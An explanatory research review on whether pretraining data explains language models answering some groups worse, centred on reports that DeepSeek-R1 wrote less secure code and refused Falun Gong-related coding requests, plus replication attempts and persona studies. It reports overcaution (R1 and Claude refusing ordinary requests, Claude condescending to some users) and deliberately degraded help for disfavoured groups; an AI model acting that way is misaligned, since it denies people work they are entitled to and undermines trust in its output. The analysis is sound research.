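# Does pretraining data explain why language models answer some groups worse?

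## The hypothesis and its rivals

Large language models write text and code by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The quality of their answers can depend on details of a request that are irrelevant to the task. Some of these details, such as a name, a place, a stated identity or a dialect, point to a group of people and are called *group cues* here. A *quality gap* is a difference in correctness, security or completeness between answers to the same task when only the group cue changes.

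*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a report by the American security firm CrowdStrike, describes a gap in DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt contained only a coding task, and in 27.2% when the prompt added that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. This comparison changes both the type of system and the location. A *matched control*, meaning a prompt identical to the test prompt except for the group cue, would have mentioned the industrial control system but not Tibet. Someone may have intended the gap, but a model trained to continue text could also produce it without anyone intending it, if Tibet appears beside poor code more often than beside good code in its pretraining data.

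### How a model learns to continue text

*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, describes the procedure. The developer splits a huge body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the network assign a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters to give more probability to the token that came next in the text. The procedure doesn't check whether the text is right, so if a forum answer contains code with a security hole, training makes the network more likely to predict that code.

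Pretraining produces a *base model*, which computes the probability of a continuation given the text so far, called the prompt or context. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare a base model to an author who has to model the characters in a story, since continuing a speech by Barack Obama takes some model of Obama. By the same logic, continuing a beginner's homework takes some model of a beginner's mistakes.

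*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. Developers supply dialogues between a user and an assistant and use examples, preferences or rewards to adjust the model's parameters, making helpful and accurate replies more likely and inaccurate or harmful ones less likely. Marks and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, argue that post-training refines one of the many characters a base model can produce, and that the underlying model still predicts text. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, the context can still pull an assistant's answer towards the kind of text found in similar contexts in its training data.

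According to the *co-occurrence explanation*, a model answers a group worse because the training text near mentions of that group is of lower quality, and the model imitates it.

### Models that do worse than they can

Imitation of this kind requires a model that could do better but doesn't. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the code model Codex, predicted that Codex would complete insecure code with more insecure code, regardless of whether it could write secure code. In the paper's own test, Codex wrote worse code after prompts with subtle bugs than after clean ones, and instructing it to write correct code helped only a little. The gap grew with model size, although larger models wrote correct code more often even after buggy prompts. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) classifies the result as "unwanted imitation". Buggy code in the training data tends to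 be followed by more buggy code, so a bug is often the better prediction.

A chess experiment isolates the mechanism more cleanly. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained small models only to predict the next character in text records of 16 million online games. The models received neither the rules nor the players' ratings, but a linear probe (a simple classifier that takes the network's internal activations as input) could distinguish games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050. Its accuracy was 90.5% on the larger model, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network of the same shape. The model had learned to estimate players' skill because skill helps predict the next move.

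The larger model scored 69.6% against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish, but 16.7% when each game started from 20 random moves. The probe classed 99.4% of these openings as low-skill play. Karvonen then subtracted the model's average activations in weak games from those in strong games, and added the difference to its activations while it played from the random openings. The score rose to 43.2%, so the model still had much of the ability it appeared to have lost. The score didn't recover fully, possibly because strange positions are harder for a model trained on few like them.

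In both experiments the context contained the bad work itself. A group cue contains none, so the co-occurrence explanation also requires that a name alone can serve as evidence of quality. An early hint that it can comes from *Asleep at the Keyboard*, in which Pearce (2021) gave the coding assistant GitHub Copilot the same database task with different names in the author line. Copilot produced vulnerable code in 4 of 25 suggestions with the name of Andrey Petrov, lead author of the Python library urllib3, and in 11 of 24 with Pearce's own name. This was a single task with few suggestions per name, and Petrov's name was presumably also far more common in public code than Pearce's. The result may show that a name can matter, but it provides little evidence about why.

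### The hidden-quality formula

Suppose every document in the training data is either low or high quality, but isn't labeled as either. A good predictor has to estimate the quality from the words. If we treat quality as a hidden concept with two values, this is a special case of the setup in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), where a hidden concept generates each document and a trained model infers the concept from the prompt.

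Let e_low be the chance that a solution in a low-quality document is flawed, and e_high the same chance for a high-quality one. A model that imitates its data faithfully will, for a task with group cue g, produce flawed answers at the rate

e(g) = P(low | task, g) · e_low + P(high | task, g) · e_high

The group enters only through P(low | task, g), the probability that a document with this task and this mention is a poor one. Bayes' rule, written in odds, gives that probability:

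P(low | task, g) / P(high | task, g) = [P(low | task) / P(high | task)] × [P(g | task, low) / P(g | task, high)]

The last factor is the *mention ratio*, which is how many times more common mentions of the group are in low-quality documents than in high-quality documents of the same kind.

As an invented example, suppose half the solutions in poor documents are flawed and a tenth of those in good documents are (e_low = 0.5, e_high = 0.1). Of 1,000 documents that deal with the task, 200 are poor and 800 are good. Without a group cue, P(low) is 0.2 and the model errs in 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 18% of cases. Now suppose the group's name appears in 8 of the poor documents and 12 of the good ones. Among these 20 documents, P(low) is 0.4, so the error rate rises to 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 26%. The odds of low quality rise from 0.25 to 0.67, a factor of about 2.7. This factor is the mention ratio,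 since 4% of poor documents mention the group and 1.5% of good ones do. A sizeable gap can therefore arise even when most of the documents that mention the group are good, as they are here.

Someone with access to the training data can test the hypothesis without running the model, by collecting documents like the test tasks, grading them, and counting mentions of the group. If the ratio is near 1, the co-occurrence explanation fails for that group and that kind of task, however large the gap in the model's answers. If the ratio is below 1, the cue should improve the answers.

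The mention ratio needed to explain a given rise in errors depends on the two error rates, which nobody knows in advance. If poor documents were flawed only 30% of the time, the same rise from 18% to 26% would require P(low) to go from 0.4 to 0.8, a mention ratio of 6. Under the formula, e(g) also can't exceed e_low, so if a model errs more often with the cue than poor human work does, something else must be contributing.

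The formula depends on two assumptions that could easily be false. The first is that e_low and e_high are the same for every group, so that the cue shifts only the estimate of quality. The second is that a mention in a prompt is the same kind of evidence as a mention in a document. CrowdStrike's prompts described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code for some organisation in some place, and hardly any web page or code file reads like that. The association would have to carry over from, say, the comments in a public code project to such an instruction.

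### Three rival explanations

The same gap could arise in other ways.

- **Directive explanation.** A developer or authority deliberately had the model withhold or spoil help for the group.
- **Inferred-badness explanation.** The model has learned to regard the group as bad and behaves badly when a prompt mentions it.
- **Scarcity explanation.** The training data holds too little about the group, whatever its quality.

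Most of these explanations were circulating soon after the first reports on DeepSeek. A Washington Post article, excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, gave three possibilities from a CrowdStrike executive and other experts: sabotage under government directives, uneven training data, and a model that infers on its own that a rebellious region should get flawed code. CrowdStrike later reported that DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained R1 to write insecure code. It leaned towards the third explanation, attributing the behaviour to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad examples can make it behave badly more broadly.

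The explanations overlap more than their definitions suggest. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet and Taiwan queries* offers the training-data explanation that regions like Tibet may have fewer high-quality programming sources. Whether that is scarcity or co-occurrence depends on what happens to the low-quality sources. In the invented example, halving both the 8 poor and the 12 good documents leaves the mention ratio unchanged, and the model just has less to learn from. Removing 9 of the good documents and none of the poor ones raises the low-quality share from 40% to 73%. Only this second kind of loss strengthens the co-occurrence explanation.

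Scarcity alone also doesn't easily explain results on tasks like CrowdStrike's. A model trained on little text about Tibet should do badly on Tibetan tax law, but it is not obvious why it should fail to secure a login form, unless an unfamiliar word in the prompt itself disrupts the output. Extreme scarcity also works against co-occurrence, because a model has little chance to learn what sort of code goes with a name that appears only a handful of times in its training data.

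Inferred badness may also come from the corpus. News, propaganda and forum threads can be full of hostile statements about a group without containing any code. A model could learn from them that the group deserves harm, or that someone working for it has bad intentions, and write worse code as a result. The co-occurrence explanation instead requires poor work to appear near the group's name. A count of negative statements about Falun Gong, for example, is therefore evidence for inferred badness but does not directly measure the mention ratio for code. If the model is imitating careless work, its errors should resemble amateurs' mistakes and be limited to the kinds of task where the group's documents are poor. If it has learned hostility, its answers on tasks other than code should also be worse.

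Deliberate acts can work through any of these routes. The Post's training-data explanation included the possibility that someone had intentionally tampered with some of the code, but even then the model would only be imitating what appears near the group's name. A censor who orders a developer to remove a group from the data creates scarcity. Political training meant only to make a model repeat an official line could produce inferred badness as a side effect, which is roughly CrowdStrike's guess. The directive explanation is narrower, because it requires that someone intended the model to give the group worse help and succeeded.

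### What post-training should do to a corpus effect

Post-training rewards good answers whoever is asking, so it ought to shrink a gap that comes from pretraining. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, make it possible to say by how much, at least for an idealised case. A common recipe maximises a reward while penalising the model for moving away from the base model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The best possible result of that recipe gives an answer x the probability

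π\*(x) = (1/Z) · π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

where π₀ is the base model, r the reward, β the strength of the penalty and Z a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The base model's preferences are still in there, as a factor.

Korbak and colleagues do not discuss group cues, but their analysis can be extended to them. If the reward depends only on whether an answer is flawed, training multiplies the odds of a flaw by the same factor for every prompt. If that factor is one tenth, the error rates of 18% and 26% fall to 2.1% and 3.4%, and the gap shrinks from 8 percentage points to a little over 1. The odds ratio between the two prompts stays at 1.6. The ratio of the error rates rises from 1.44 to 1.58, so the group is slightly worse off in relative terms. Whether post-training has fixed the gap therefore depends on which measure is used.

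Real training departs from the formula in both directions. A weak penalty, or a large reward for being right, drives both error rates towards zero, and the gap between them shrinks too. But if neither the human raters nor the automatic checks notice a flaw, such as a security hole, the factor is 1 and the gap doesn't change. Raters can also add to the gap, and Korbak and colleagues mention possible bias among crowdworkers over varieties of language. The penalty may matter less than the equation suggests, since *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that in practice an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training early.

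Associations learned in pretraining can outlast post-training. The most direct experiment on this concerns AI systems rather than groups of people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only what the data contained about AI. They then had the models, in the role of an AI assistant, choose between well-behaved and harmful actions. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AIs, around 1% of the data, cut harmful choices from 45% to 9%. After identical post-training, and with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates were 9% for that model and 34% for the unmodified baseline.

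However, the co-occurrence explanation also requires bad associations to last, and the same experiment gives much less support for that. Documents about misbehaving AIs raised harmful choices only from 45% to 51%, and had no effect on questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents. After post-training, the model trained on them made fewer harmful choices than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target, though they found the opposite when they added such documents only late in training. They also did not test reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check decides what counts as correct, which is a serious omission for code.

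Post-training can also make a model sensitive to cues it used to ignore. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) studied seven biases in which something in the prompt, such as an answer suggested by the user, sways the model's reply. Base models almost never followed the cues, but their post-trained versions did. The study did not look at groups, but its results mean that a gap in how well a finished assistant answers different groups is not, by itself, evidence about pretraining.

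*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes a way to test whether a model's cognitive biases come from pretraining or finetuning. If they come from finetuning, models finetuned on the same data should have similar biases. If they come from pretraining, a model's biases should stay much the same whichever dataset it is finetuned on. The paper concludes that the biases originate in pretraining and that finetuning modifies them. Comparing a base model with its assistant version is easier but can mislead, because some base models are no longer shaped only by human text. The developers of Qwen2.5, a Chinese model family, used earlier post-trained models to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it.

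## The DeepSeek-R1 code tests and the attempt to repeat them

The Washington Post reported CrowdStrike's results on 16 September 2025, according to Stratfor's *DeepSeek's Chatbot Writes Code With More Security Flaws for Politically Sensitive Groups* (2025), and CrowdStrike published its own account on 20 November. Each account has numbers that the other lacks. The 27.2% rate for an industrial control system based in Tibet comes from CrowdStrike's account, while the rate for its matched control comes from the Post's article.

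### How CrowdStrike ran the tests

CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in 10 security categories, including database interactions, web development and cryptography. The researchers kept the tasks the same and varied the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the user's request. Each system prompt began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code" and could continue with a type of organisation ("for a cybersecurity company"), a place or group ("based in Taiwan"), or both.

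This prompt had 121 versions, including the bare sentence. The published lists add up to 121 if the researchers combined 12 generic contexts with 9 geopolitical settings, counting "none" among both the 12 and the 9, and used 13 named organisations on their own. They sent every combination of task and system prompt five times, which gives each model 250 responses per system prompt and 30,250 in total.

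CrowdStrike ran the full 671-billion-parameter R1 from its openly released weights to avoid any filters in DeepSeek's app or API. Fu (2025) reports in *DeepSeek Has 'Kill Switch' to Shut Down Topics That Beijing Wants Censored* that the comparison models included Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's o3-mini.

Another language model then scored each response from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check this judge, a human annotator scored 85 of the responses. The judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy, which means eight mistakes in the 85 responses. Its F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed flaws, was 0.89. Together, these figures imply that the annotator found more than a third of the sample vulnerable. The judge marked only 19% of R1's baseline answers as vulnerable, so the sample probably included other responses too.

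Random mistakes by the judge would make a real gap look smaller. If the judge were wrong 9% of the time on both vulnerable and secure code, the measured gap would be about four fifths of the true one. A judge that was stricter with code for Tibet would be a bigger problem, because it could create a gap where none exists. CrowdStrike doesn't report whether the judge could see the system prompt, how accurate it was for each trigger, or which scores counted as vulnerable.

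### What R1 did

The Post's article, as excerpted by Slashdot, adds two figures to the 19% for the bare prompt and the 27.2% for Tibet. They are 22.8% for industrial control systems in general and 42.1% when the Islamic State would be running them. The Post described the prompts as requests for programs that run control systems. Under the design that CrowdStrike published in November, however, R1 would have received the same 50 tasks each time, and only the system prompt would have mentioned a control system.

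CrowdStrike reports that several modifiers had statistically significant effects, and that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code. It gives no rates for these modifiers apart from the Tibet example, and none for the Western models with any of them, so readers can't tell whether those models also wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned Tibet.

The company did test a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-distill-llama-70B, and found much the same pattern, often more extreme. Developers make a distilled model by training an existing model on a larger one's responses. This one started from Llama, which Meta had pretrained, so its bias can't have come directly from DeepSeek's pretraining data.

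R1 also refused 45% of requests for Falun Gong and, according to the Post, 61% of those for the Islamic State. Western models also refused to help the Islamic State but almost always wrote code for Falun Gong. R1 writes out its reasoning before answering, and CrowdStrike found that in the refused Falun Gong requests this reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the task, followed by a one-line refusal as the answer. No outside filter was running, so the behaviour had to come from the model's weights, and CrowdStrike called it an "intrinsic kill switch".

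In one example from the November post, R1 wrote secure PHP code for handling PayPal payments when the prompt did not say who the code was for. When the prompt added "for a financial institution based in Tibet", R1 wrote secret values directly into the code, extracted user data unsafely and produced invalid PHP. Fu describes this as R1 learning that a financial institution was in Tibet, but CrowdStrike's comparison prompt mentioned neither a financial institution nor Tibet.

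In the second example, from a follow-up study, R1 built a complete web application for a Uyghur community centre. It had a working signup form and an admin panel but no authentication, so anyone could open the panel and see the users' data. Severe flaws appeared every time CrowdStrike repeated the request, and 35% of the versions hashed passwords insecurely or not at all. A football fan club's website had milder flaws. CrowdStrike doesn't give the number of repetitions or a score for the fan club, and the Uyghur prompt contained several triggers, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the group's name.

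### Who offered which explanation

Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, and other experts gave the Post a training-data explanation. As Slashdot quotes it, projects from regions like Tibet or Xinjiang might come from less experienced developers, while repositories focused on the United States might be cleaner, possibly to help DeepSeek win customers there. The point about less experienced developers is close to the co-occurrence explanation. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* describes a difference in quantity, with far more training material for American coders than for Tibetan ones, which is the scarcity explanation. It also reports that the most secure code in the tests was for American clients.

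The Post's experts suggested a possible motive for such a directive. Flawed code harms an opponent less obviously than a refusal would, and it leaves openings for later hacking. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Post that people had worried about this "largely without evidence".

By November CrowdStrike favoured emergent misalignment over deliberate training as the explanation, though it said it lacked the information to determine the cause. It pointed to Chinese rules that require generative AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". If DeepSeek added training steps to comply, R1 may have learned negative associations with words like "Falun Gong", and these may have affected the code it wrote. CrowdStrike didn't test this explanation against the others.

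A Slashdot commenter proposed a more mundane explanation, that an irrelevant detail may distract a reasoning model, which uses part of its reasoning to work out why a to-do list is for Falun Gong. In that case, "the Monty Python movie crew" should make the code similarly insecure. CrowdStrike's tests partly check this, because "based in the USA" is just as irrelevant to the tasks, and American projects reportedly received the most secure code. However, a familiar country may be less distracting than a banned spiritual movement, and the published list contains no obscure but politically harmless group.

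### How strong the numbers are

Each rate is presumably based on 250 responses. If the responses were independent, a rate p would have a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/250), or about 2.5 percentage points at 19% and 2.8 at 27.2%. The standard error of a difference between two rates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

| Comparison | Difference (points) | Standard error (points) | Difference ÷ standard error |
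|---|---|---|---|
| Control system in Tibet (27.2%) and bare prompt (19%) | 8.2 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Control system in Tibet (27.2%) and control system (22.8%) | 4.4 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| Control system (22.8%) and bare prompt (19%) | 3.8 | 3.6 | 1.0 |

The headline difference just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.03). Against the matched control, the difference is about half as large and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). The 95% interval for the effect of adding Tibet runs from about −3 to +12 points, so these two rates are compatible with no effect and also with one larger than the headline figure. The relative increase, which CrowdStrike reports as "almost 50%", is 43% on the rounded rates and 19% against the matched control.

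CrowdStrike could also compare 120 prompts with the bare one. If no modifier had an effect, about six would pass a 5% test by chance, about three of them towards worse code. The comparisons also aren't independent. They all use the same 250 baseline responses, so an unusually good baseline run would make every modifier look harmful. The Bonferroni correction, a standard adjustment for multiple tests, requires a difference of about 3.5 standard errors for 120 tests, and the Tibet example falls far short.

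Choosing an example after seeing the results makes this worse. If all 120 prompts had a true rate of 19%, the highest measured rate would still be around 25% on average. CrowdStrike's phrase "up to 50%" suggests that 27.2% was among the highest rates for the politically sensitive triggers, and that rate is much less surprising as the highest of many than as the result of a single planned test.

The responses aren't independent, since they come in groups of five per task and some tasks are harder to do securely than others. If CrowdStrike had used different tasks for each prompt, this clustering would make the standard errors too small. It used the same 50, so an analysis can compare results on the same task across prompts, which removes much of the variation in difficulty. If half the variance lay between tasks and mentioning Tibet affected all tasks alike, the standard error of the 4.4-point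 difference would fall to 2.7 points. The difference would then be 1.6 standard errors, still less than two. If mentioning Tibet affected some tasks much more than others, its effect on tasks outside these 50 would be more uncertain.

The full data could allow a much stronger test. If the 121 prompts break down as the lists suggest, 12 of them mention Tibet, and each has a counterpart with the same context and no place. Pooling the responses would give 3,000 with Tibet and 3,000 without, for a standard error of about one point, which is enough to detect a three-point gap fairly reliably. CrowdStrike's statements about Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet may be based on such a pooled comparison, but the company has published neither the test it used nor a table of rates.

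It is also unclear whether all four rates come from one run. The 45% refusal rate for Falun Gong appears in both the Post's article and the November post, which suggests that they share data. The 22.8% rate is exactly 57 of 250 responses, but 42.1% isn't a possible share of 250, since 105 would be 42.0% and 106 would be 42.4%. Refusals may explain this. If R1 refused 61% of the requests in this configuration, at most 39% of responses could contain code, so the 42.1% must be a share of the answered requests only.

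That would leave about 97 answers for the Islamic State. The difference from 22.8% would then be 3.4 standard errors, compared with 4.7 for a full set of 250. This would be much stronger evidence than the Tibet figure but would narrowly miss the corrected threshold. R1 may also have refused some kinds of task more often than others, which would leave a different mix of tasks from the control. Neither account describes how CrowdStrike handled this.

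### The failed replication

Kroiz and Singh, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, tried to reproduce the effect as part of MATS, a research mentorship programme in AI safety. They ran four kinds of test with R1:

- They followed CrowdStrike's method with two of its prominent triggers and a control, on 20 tasks with five responses each. A model graded the code from 1 to 5.
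- They replaced the grade with a yes-or-no question for each task, such as whether the code was vulnerable to SQL injection (an attack that smuggles database commands into user input).
- They tested general coding ability, with problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and with custom problems in the style of SWE-bench, which asks models to fix faults in existing software.
- They ran the two triggers and the control on 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a dataset by Meta and CrowdStrike. Static analysis, a program that scans code for insecure patterns, did the grading.

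None of the security tests showed a noticeable difference between the triggers and the control, and R1 appeared to solve the general coding problems normally.

The authors warn that the failure may be due to their approach. CrowdStrike's post left out many design details, and neither author has a background in security, which matters for writing a judge's instructions. The first test supports their caution, because the judge marked 85% of the code as vulnerable even without a trigger, compared with 19% in CrowdStrike's tests. A reader suspected false positives, then read some of the responses and concluded that R1's code really was that insecure. Either way, the tasks or the standard of judgement must have been very different from CrowdStrike's, and when most of the code is already marked as vulnerable, a trigger has less room to raise the rate.

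The tests were also small. If the true rates were CrowdStrike's 19% and 27.2%, a test with 100 responses per condition would find a statistically significant difference only about 28% of the time. If the true difference were the 4.4 points found against the matched control, it would do so about 11% of the time. The CyberSecEval test had 282 responses per condition. At similar rates, it would detect the larger difference nearly two-thirds of the time and the smaller one less than a quarter of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a 4.4-point difference requires about 1,500 responses per prompt, although comparing responses to the same task across conditions could reduce that number. Kroiz and Singh's results are therefore evidence against a large and general effect of these triggers, but they provide little evidence for or against an effect of a few points.

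Their results on refusals are harder to reconcile with CrowdStrike's. In the SWE-bench-style problems, they told R1 that it worked for a company that aimed to promote Falun Gong ideology and take over its Chinese competitors. R1 still did the work, and began to refuse only when they added that the company was affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group". A refusal rate near CrowdStrike's 45% should be obvious even in a small sample, and counting refusals doesn't require security expertise.

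The prompts differed, which may be the whole reason. The two teams may also have used versions of R1 that behave differently. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1's answers to 100 questions on topics sensitive in China with those of mostly Western models. The publicly released R1 deviated clearly from the others, but the version hosted by Amazon Web Services (AWS) did not. The two versions were nearly indistinguishable on sensitive American topics. The audit didn't test code, but its results are a reason to record exactly which copy of R1 a replication uses. Kroiz and Singh don't mention in their post how they accessed theirs.

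### A later test on newer models

*What's in America's Code?* (2026), by the American defence contractor Booz Allen, is the closest thing to a later replication, but it uses newer models and emphasises a different group. It tested four Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4-Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, using CrowdStrike's opening sentence with 27 triggers, among them Tibet, Falun Gong and Uyghurs. It also added harmless controls that CrowdStrike's main study lacked, such as a local restaurant and a hobby photographer.

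The published security results, however, cover only code for a US federal agency. Compared with tests that had no trigger, the vulnerability score rose by 130% for Qwen3-Coder, 20% for MiniMax M2.5 and 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. It didn't change for Kimi K2.5 and fell by 18% for Claude. The report gives no margins of error. According to Booz Allen's technical appendix, the team ran 3,389 tests but could score only 1,016 for vulnerabilities because of refusals. If those were spread evenly over the five models and 27 triggers, each model would have seven or eight scored runs per trigger, although the team repeated its key tests up to 15 times.

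The comparison also shares a weakness with CrowdStrike's headline figure, because adding "for a United States federal agency" to the prompt changes both the type of organisation and the country. The trigger list includes a Chinese central government agency, which would be a closer control, but Booz Allen doesn't report how vulnerable the code written for that agency was. For Taiwanese independence and the Hong Kong democracy movement, the main report mentions strong refusals or "noticeably more vulnerable code" without giving rates. The 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro therefore neither confirms nor refutes CrowdStrike's findings about Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong.

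Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally, but it recommends banning Chinese models from US government work and critical infrastructure. Lukasz Olejnik, a research fellow at King's College London, told Fox News that the study's evidence was insufficient to support its causal claims, and that including political or institutional keywords that real users would rarely type may itself change a model's output. The independent researcher Lennart Heim found the study credible. He considered deliberate triggers implausible and suspected a side effect of fine-tuning the model to follow Chinese government positions. He expected the difference in security to be small in practice.

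Here too, it is unclear how the team accessed the models. The main report lists cloud access and local hosting among the factors in its tests, while a company representative told Fox News that the team had used the Chinese models online. Heim said that models accessed online may be more prone to bias.

DeepSeek had not responded to the Post when Tom's Hardware covered the story, and it did not respond to Fu in December 2025. None of the four Chinese developers replied to Fox News in 2026.

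## Tests that state who the user is

CrowdStrike and Booz Allen varied the organisation that would use the code. Other researchers describe the person asking and leave the task unchanged. They check each response against a key or hidden tests, so they don't need a model to judge the answers.

### Eighteen developers and the same 1,055 problems

Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B on the 1,055 competition-style Python problems in LiveCodeBench. Each model attempted every problem once with a neutral prompt and once for each of 18 personas. The personas combined three nationalities (Brazilian, Indian and Spanish), three genders (woman, man and non-binary) and two levels of experience (one year and seven years). The persona prompts told the model that it was assisting a developer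 with this background, and didn't ask it to play that developer. The final dataset has over 35,000 programs.

The researchers tried five ways of stating the user's background and chose the one that most reliably made the model mention it. This probably makes the cue stronger than in ordinary use, but the outputs show that the models detected it. Gemini included greetings such as "Olá" or "Namaste" in 65% of its responses, and GPT-OSS referred to nationality in 70% of its reasoning traces.

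Gemini solved 67.6% of the problems with the neutral prompt and fewer with every persona, by 0.2 to 3.6 percentage points. Gupta and colleagues give the average loss as 1.54 points, but the 18 differences they list average 1.67. GPT-OSS solved 36.7% with the neutral prompt and more with every persona, by 3.4 to 5.7 points. The abstract gives these opposite results, but the introduction wrongly describes lower correctness as a pattern in both models.

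All 18 losses are measured against the same neutral run, so they are weaker evidence than they look. CrowdStrike's shared baseline had the same weakness. Only the loss for the Indian non-binary junior developer stayed significant after correction for 18 tests. Gemini solved 78 problems only with the neutral prompt and 40 only with this persona. For the other personas, the differences and odds ratios imply about 110 such disagreements each. If these were all random, each run's score would have a standard error of about 0.7 points, and the average loss would be a little over two standard errors. With 18 neutral runs instead of one, the standard error of the average loss would fall from about 0.7 points to 0.2. The team checked repeated runs on only 30 problems, which is too few to detect a shift of one or two points.

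Much of the gain for GPT-OSS may come from finishing more responses rather than from programming better. Many of its responses ran out of output tokens before reaching a solution. After retries, 275 responses to the neutral prompt were still missing, compared with an average of 203 per persona. The published percentages fit a total of 1,055 problems, so the missing responses seem to count as failures. In that case, GPT-OSS finished about 72 more responses with a typical persona than with the neutral prompt, and solved about 48 more problems. Among finished responses, it was right about 50% of the time with the neutral prompt and 51% with a persona, though these two sets aren't equally difficult, since three quarters of the missing responses were to hard problems.

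A security scanner found no pattern by persona in either model's code. It flagged 40 issues in Gemini's roughly 20,000 programs and 916 in GPT-OSS's 16,117, nearly all of low severity. Competition problems rarely involve logins, databases or stored passwords, so this result has little bearing on CrowdStrike's tasks.

Gemini's code also scored 2 to 10 points below its baseline of 75.6 on a maintainability index with every persona. Gupta and colleagues call these effects negligible in the abstract but class two of them as large in the results. They warn that text in the developer's native language may affect the index. GPT-OSS showed no significant difference.

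### Biographies before exam questions

An earlier study found much larger drops in accuracy. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 science questions from SciQ. The models saw each question with a short user biography before it and, as a control, with no biography. All three did significantly worse on TruthfulQA for less educated users and for non-native speakers.

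The non-native speakers' biographies were in broken English, so they changed the wording of the prompt as well as the stated identity. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested prompts of varying fluency in *Lost in Translation* and found that wording can matter by itself. In a further experiment, Poole-Dayan and colleagues separated the two better by writing pairs of biographies that differed in education but had very similar language and the same hobbies. The table gives the percentage of SciQ questions that each model answered correctly.

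| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed. Claude's fell by 26 points for the less educated Iranian and by at most four for anyone else. Llama 3's dropped sharply with every biography, almost as much for the educated American as for the less educated Iranian. But in another experiment, with biographies based on those of real PhD students, Llama 3 scored 89% to 91% for Americans, Iranians and Chinese. Something in the text other than the user's group must have caused much of Llama's drop.

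Claude's accuracy dropped partly because it refused some questions, and refusals count against accuracy. It refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when no biography was given. For some users from Iran or Russia, it declined to explain nuclear power or reproductive anatomy, although it answered the same questions for others. In some refusals, it told users that a question seemed to be outside their life experience. Claude is unlikely to have learned such replies from poor web text, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that post-training discouraged it from answering users it might mislead.

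Poole-Dayan and colleagues published their study in conference proceedings in March 2026, but the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models and found smaller differences. In that study, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on TruthfulQA varied by up to 3.8 points across 18 stated identities. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of five open-weight models, found that a stated identity changed the length of answers but did not weaken their safety warnings. All these experiments use invented or adapted users and mostly benchmark questions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues call for tests in more natural settings, including existing records of real conversations.

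### The user's identity and the model's role

A prompt can assign an identity to the user or to the model. A model told to play a beginner is following instructions when it makes a beginner's mistakes, so a low score in that role doesn't show that beginners get worse help.

Models can confuse the user's identity with their own, as Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2024) found in *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models*. They gave GPT-3.5 various system prompts and then asked about its own identity and the user's. GPT-3.5 claimed the identity as its own in 77% of checks when the prompt contained only "I am" and an identity, but never when "You are a helpful assistant" came first.

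They also compared the two kinds of prompt on Llama 2 70B, using the same 31 identities and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The identities that lowered accuracy included "Caucasian" and "Asian" when the prompt stated the user's identity, and "gay" and "lesbian" when it gave the model a role. Results from role-play therefore can't substitute for results about users.

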